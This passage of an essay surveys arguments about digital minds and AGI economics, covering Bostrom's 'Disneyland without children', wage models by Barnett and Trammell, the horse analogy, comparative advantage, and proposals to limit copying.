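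Bostrom also worried that there might eventually be nobody to be happy or unhappy. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he supposed that engineers learn to split an em's mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An em rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and then one that makes its personal decisions. Modules built to a common standard work with more partners and earn more, so minds become more and more alike. An em that insists on doing its own thinking, like someone who knits their own cardigans, loses out over time to more efficient competitors.

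This process might end in a rich and brilliant economy with no conscious beings in it. Bostrom called this "an uninhabited society" in 2004. He added the phrase "a Disneyland without children" when he retold the story, with few changes, in *Superintelligence*.

Outsourcing mental tasks wouldn't necessarily remove consciousness. A person who uses a calculator is still conscious, and a network of modules might be conscious too. Bostrom admitted we don't know which structures are conscious. He also conceded, in both the paper and the book, that human-like minds might be the most efficient kind. A mathematics module might work well only with the language module it developed alongside, in which case outsourcing would be nearly useless. But he saw no compelling reason to count on this. Software can easily copy modules and send large amounts of data between minds, which brains can't do, so the best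 design for software may look nothing like a brain.

One advantage of unconscious workers is that they couldn't suffer. A reader of Caplan's review suggested removing self-awareness from ems and keeping the intellect. Hanson replied that we know of no part of the brain that we could cut out to remove self-awareness while leaving the rest working. Bostrom accepted in 2004 that unconscious robots could benefit conscious beings by making them richer. But he thought it would be a disaster if conscious beings died out, and also if they survived as a dwindling share of the world while unconscious competitors took the rest. The second judgement assumes that it is a loss when possible lives never begin, which not everyone accepts.

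His 2004 paper also describes a milder outcome, in which workers stay conscious but lose humour, love and play, and spend their lives improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humour, love and play have survived evolution so far, partly because they often advertise hidden qualities, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubted that this would protect them, because digital minds may have no mates to impress and an auditor could check their abilities more efficiently. Even if such displays survived, they might resemble the Kwakiutl potlatch, in which rival chiefs destroyed their own wealth in public.

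The blogger Scott Alexander was more pessimistic than Bostrom. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he argued that brutal competition among minds that can edit themselves and each other must strip away everything that isn't as productive as possible, including family and art. He found one faint hope in Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid follow a few simple rules and can form patterns that copy themselves. An economy of tiny, unthinking agents might also produce patterns that copied themselves, evolved and perhaps became intelligent, without the agents noticing. Alexander said this half of the essay should have been a science fiction story. He gave no reason to think the outcome likely, and he added that the new minds might fall into a Malthusian trap of their own.

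He is also too pessimistic. Competition eliminates a hobby only when the hobbyist has to live on what it earns, or when more efficient rivals can take the hobbyist's property. In the earlier example, the slow-growing clan had about 9,300 units of capital per member and could afford many hobbies as long as the law protected it.

Bostrom himself recommended agnosticism, and wrote that he was not claiming the bad outcomes would happen. He was attacking the belief that evolution can be trusted to improve things because it has led from simple replicators to creatures with minds and language. Suppose life dies out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it begins, before producing anyone who can think about its history. Everyone who does think about it would still look back on a long run of success. We therefore can't infer from our own history whether such success was likely, and even if progress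 has been dependable so far, it might stop. His argument also gives no grounds for being sure that ems would be miserable, because it doesn't give a probability for misery.

Given this uncertainty, Bostrom wanted someone to keep the power to intervene if the workers' lives went badly. He also wanted ems to have a way to end their lives if they preferred death. This second safeguard may be weak, because employers would have a strong incentive to copy the workers who never used it.

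## Objections from 2015 to 2026: wages, horses and limits on copying

The human workforce has grown enormously since the Industrial Revolution, and wages have risen anyway. Billions of extra digital workers might therefore do wages no harm. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, tried to work out when they would. He wrote for the research group Epoch AI about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant technology that can replace human workers in every task. In his model, output is

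Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where L is labour, human and machine together, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is productivity. The exponents add up to 1. The wage is the marginal product of labour, which here equals a × Y / L. With illustrative exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, it changes as follows:

| Change | Wage afterwards, as a share of the old wage |
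|---|---|
| Labour grows a thousandfold | 6 per cent |
| Labour and capital both grow a thousandfold | 50 per cent |
| The same, and productivity doubles | 100 per cent |
| Labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, and land plays no part in production | 100 per cent |

Wages crash if AGIs multiply much faster than the equipment they work with. Barnett thought this could happen, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would require long planning and many permits. But AGIs could also help build railways and do research. He therefore thought wages might hold up or even rise for many years after AGI arrived.

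He was more pessimistic about the long run because he expected innovation to run out. If productivity grew by just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, nothing offsets the shortage of land and energy, and each additional AGI lowers the wage a little. As in Hanson's account, wages stop falling only when they reach the cost of running a machine worker. AGIs might also bid up the price of land until a human's wage no longer bought enough food.

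Barnett put the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal guesses that allow for laws protecting human jobs and for customers who prefer human workers. He was still fairly optimistic about human welfare, since people could live on dividends, state support or charity instead of wages.

The model gives less support to the gloomier odds than it seems to. With land's exponent at 0.1, labour and capital must grow ten-billion-fold to cut the wage to a tenth. If both doubled every year, that would take about 33 years, and productivity growth of 7 per cent a year would cancel the fall. Land may matter even less than that exponent implies. *The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, by Eden and Kuruc, reports that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of global income, a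 share that has shown no trend in fifty years even though the population doubled. Eden and Kuruc conclude that a larger population probably makes people richer, because it produces more ideas. However, they assume that the population stays fairly close to its historical range, and copying would push it out of that range. If land became the main thing that machines could not make more of, its share of income might grow well beyond 5 per cent.

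### When full automation raises wages

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell argued that human wages need not fall even if a robot can do the same work with a kilowatt-hour of electricity. A common intuition is that nobody would pay a person a decent wage for work a robot can do for the price of that electricity. Trammell replied that if a kilowatt-hour can produce that much, it may become expensive, which would make the owners of power stations rich.

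In almost every economic model, full automation greatly raises output and greatly reduces workers' share of it. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which effect is larger. Trammell found that this depends on whether machines still complement people slightly and on how output changes when labour and capital both double.

| If labour and capital double, output | Machines still complement people a little | Machines are perfect substitutes |
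|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | unclear | wage falls |
| exactly doubles | wage rises | unclear |
| more than doubles | wage rises | wage rises |

When machines are perfect substitutes and output exactly doubles, wages depend on how much capital it takes to build a robot that can replace one person. Wages rise if robots are expensive compared with the tools that people and robots use, and fall if robots are cheap, as in Hanson's growth model.

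The table assumes that all capital is alike. Trammell also considered an economy in which investors can put money either into machines that work alone or into tools for human workers. As the first kind becomes more productive, investors move their money into it, people have fewer tools to work with, and wages can fall towards zero even with unlimited land. If capital earns a third of the income in the human sector, the wage is proportional to

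B / √A

where A is the productivity of machines working alone and B measures the technology that makes people more productive. If A grows by 10 per cent a year, B has to grow by almost 5 per cent just to keep the wage where it is. This threat to wages looks nearer than Barnett's shortage of land, because it needs neither a vast population nor an end to innovation.

Labour's share of output can also fall to zero while people still earn wages. Fortune (2026) described a Yale model in which this happens because computing power grows so much. Wages in the model never exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace the workers.

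### Comparative advantage

By early 2015 the economist Tyler Cowen had argued that smart machines would always complement human workers, though which workers they complemented would change. A doctor might become more of a friend and motivational coach, and patients who had grown rich by working with machines would pay well for that.

Cowen made a narrower case in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), a talk at Google DeepMind. He predicted more leisure but no mass unemployment, because many jobs still need humans and because of comparative advantage. He expects large numbers of people to collect data that AIs lack, take part in experiments, or travel abroad to help others adopt AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reported that Cowen expects AI to raise American growth only from 2 per cent a year to 2.5, since government, health care,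 universities and charities will adapt slowly. Slow adoption is a reason to expect human jobs to last for some time, but it doesn't determine what a data collector would earn once a machine could collect the data for less.

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties gain by trading even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can draft 100 contracts or check 50 invoices in an hour, while a human can draft one contract or check five invoices. The human should check invoices, because each hour of that work saves the AI six minutes, enough to draft ten more contracts.

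Barnett accepts this but points out that it guarantees gains from trade, not a living wage. In the example, an employer will pay the human no more than the price of six minutes of the AI's time. That is up to $20 if AI time costs $200 an hour, but only a cent if it costs 10 cents an hour. Comparative advantage therefore protects people only while AI time stays scarce, and cheap copying would make it abundant.

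### The horses again

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief warned that machines might replace workers as they had replaced horses. The comparison seemed apt when American unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982, but unemployment soon fell and has mostly stayed well below that peak since. The machines of the period took over particular tasks, and people moved to others.

The same thing had happened to horses for more than a century. A horse could pull about fifty times as much on a canal as on a road, but cheaper transport led people to move more goods, and demand for horses held up. After the railway between Liverpool and Manchester opened, the number of daily coaches on the route fell from 29 to one within about three years. But horses were still needed to take passengers and freight to and from stations, and the number of horses in British transport roughly quadrupled between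 1851 and 1901. Early tractors could plough a field but not weed between growing crops. Engines replaced horses only after engineers had improved them enough to do nearly all of the horses' work.

Comparative advantage did not keep horses in work. A World Economic Forum article (2015) substituted "horses" for workers in an economist's assurance that most workers would still have useful tasks. It noted that an additional horse was eventually "not worth its feed and care". Tractors had also made feed cheaper, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but the value of a horse's work fell further.

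In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht (2026) reports 4.3 million American horses in 1840, 27.3 million in 1920, and about 3 million farm horses and mules in 1960. These figures agree well with Kilby's series and imply a fall of almost 90 per cent from the peak.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argued that humans differ from horses in three ways. First, engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, whereas AIs are not perfect substitutes for people. A perfect substitute must replace the same number of workers in every job. If one AI can do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists, both sides gain by specialising. Even graduates and less educated workers are far from perfect substitutes for each other. Second, better technology and more capital make people more productive, whereas horses can't operate machines such as tractors. Third, humans own the AIs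 and can spend the proceeds on things that other humans make.

Tabarrok conceded that his first point is not enough to protect wages. People might produce more and still earn less if the price of what they made fell faster than their output rose. He also described two ways he could be wrong. Engineers might build fairly expensive robots with human-like abilities, which would take many jobs without making the economy much richer. Or people might live mostly in virtual reality and spend their money on status goods that only AIs could make.

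His first point also depends on the kind of digital worker. An AI built from scratch may have very different strengths from a person, but an em would have the same strengths as the person whose brain was scanned. A copy of an economist would replace one economist but would be no better at plumbing. The objection therefore doesn't apply to Hanson's original scenario, though that scenario requires a technology that is much further away.

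Albrecht developed the third point. When AI makes something cheaper, customers spend the savings on something else, which may involve human work. As goods became cheaper in the twentieth century, Americans spent more on services such as health care and restaurants, where more of each dollar goes to workers. Albrecht also cited experiments in which people valued artwork more if others could not have it, by 44 per cent for human-made art and 21 per cent for AI-made art.

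He then supposed that AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy and that human labour accounts for at least 30 per cent of the value of the rest. Workers would still receive at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5 per cent of all spending.

If workers receive 70 per cent of income today, their total pay would match its current level once the economy was about sixteen times larger. Such an expansion is plausible if AI produces the growth Bostrom expected, but it would take more than a century at Cowen's rate of 2.5 per cent a year.

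However, Albrecht argued against too extreme an outcome. He defined the horse outcome as one in which no human labour goes into anything anyone buys. Horses never lost all their work either, and Bostrom's argument requires only that wages fall too low to live on. Albrecht took more seriously a second essay by Trammell, who expects AI to keep inventing products that compete with human services. Original Coca-Cola once had half the American soda market and now has less than a fifth, because customers have so many other drinks to choose from. Concerts by human musicians might lose their audience in the same way, even if people still liked them as much as before.

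Recent evidence suggests that AIs are becoming better substitutes for people, at least for work done on a computer. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Later models have scored higher, and each improvement weakens any argument that relies on AI being unable to do most professional work. The index leaves out physical work, so it tests only part of Bostrom's premise. It also doesn't show whether freelancers will lose income or use the agents to take on more projects.

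### How long is the long run?

A different objection to Bostrom's population step is that Malthus's mechanism is too slow to matter. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025*, a post on a history blog, argues that the human population has grown more or less continuously since farming began and never reached a ceiling. By the time farmers had nearly filled the Earth, industry had changed the conditions. The post concludes that the Malthusian long run is "so long that it almost doesn't matter".

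That point is fair for farmers, although a population can grow while incomes stay close to subsistence, as happened in England for centuries. It doesn't apply to minds that owners can copy. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that changes that would take humans several centuries could happen among digital minds in a fraction of one lifetime.

Speed alone doesn't make everyone poor. Katja Grace, who ran the reading group on *Superintelligence*, doubted that humans with some capital would become poor, and the clan example shows how property could protect them. The remaining problem is how to keep the copies themselves from falling to subsistence incomes or outvoting everyone else.

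### Making parents pay

Commenters under *Superintelligence 18* proposed treating a person and all of that person's copies as one legal unit. The unit would have the same vote and the same basic income whether it had one member or 30,000, and it would have to support any copies it made.

Other commenters objected that a unit able to delete its own members could presumably abuse them too, and that a copy might change so much that it was more like a grown-up child, with a claim to leave and receive its own income. The proposer suggested an annual quota for such departures, tied to economic growth. Applicants would run very slowly or not at all until a place came up. As with Bostrom's clans, most minds could still be poor even if most units were rich.

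Shulman and Bostrom defended limits on copying by asking what rules we would accept if humans could reproduce as easily as digital minds. They imagined a machine that turned garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Governments would surely restrict its use, since a few enthusiasts could otherwise bankrupt any welfare system. Governments might require parents to post a bond that covered the child's needs, or issue a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share their vote with their duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom argued that if such rules would be fair for such humans, similar rules may be fair for digital minds.

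A bond, like a minimum endowment, protects the copy if the parent later runs out of money. But it does so only while the bond lasts, and the copy may want to make copies of its own. A quota limits the number of copies directly, though someone has to decide who gets the permits.

Shulman and Bostrom also suggested that if digital minds received 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent, each side might get nearly everything it wanted. The human share would equal today's world income once the economy was 10,000 times larger. Such a bargain would be hard to sustain when one side vastly outnumbered the other. They raised the possibility of creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold it, but acknowledged that designing minds to consent may itself be wrong.

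Hanson dislikes limits on copying. He thinks that strict control over digital minds looks a lot like slavery, and that people who want to limit reproduction undervalue lives near subsistence.

### Who could enforce a limit?

Any limit on copying gives an advantage to whoever ignores it. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, compares this kind of competitive pressure to the spread of farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Almost everyone ended up farming, although nobody had chosen that outcome. Assadi thinks modern prosperity may be a brief gap between two Malthusian periods.

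He identifies three conditions that could stop such competition. A world government could ban profitable but unwanted practices. Strong agreements between states could do the same without one. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its rivals. If none of these holds, he finds it hard to see how people could control the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an even chance of arising if the previous ones fail. The chance that none arises is then

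0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent.

Assadi treats such a figure as a lower bound, since a world government might exist and still fail to limit copying.

Agreements sometimes work without a central ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. States have also co-operated to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Copies would be much easier to hide than fishing boats, but the chip factories and power stations they depend on would not be, so an agreement might limit hardware instead. Assadi also thinks better lie detection, or ways to prove a fact without revealing military secrets, could help rivals trust each other.

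If defence were much easier than attack, a clan that limited its numbers could keep its wealth without a world government to protect it, though its neighbours could still copy themselves into poverty.

Bostrom returned to the problem in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, about life after technology has solved most practical problems. Smith writes in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* that Bostrom argues controlling population will require co-ordination across national borders, because land is finite, and that some of this co-ordination may have to happen before new technology makes agreement harder. *Book review* (2024), on the Bayesian Investor blog, criticizes Bostrom for raising the Malthusian problem but offering too little analysis for readers to guess whether it has a good answer.
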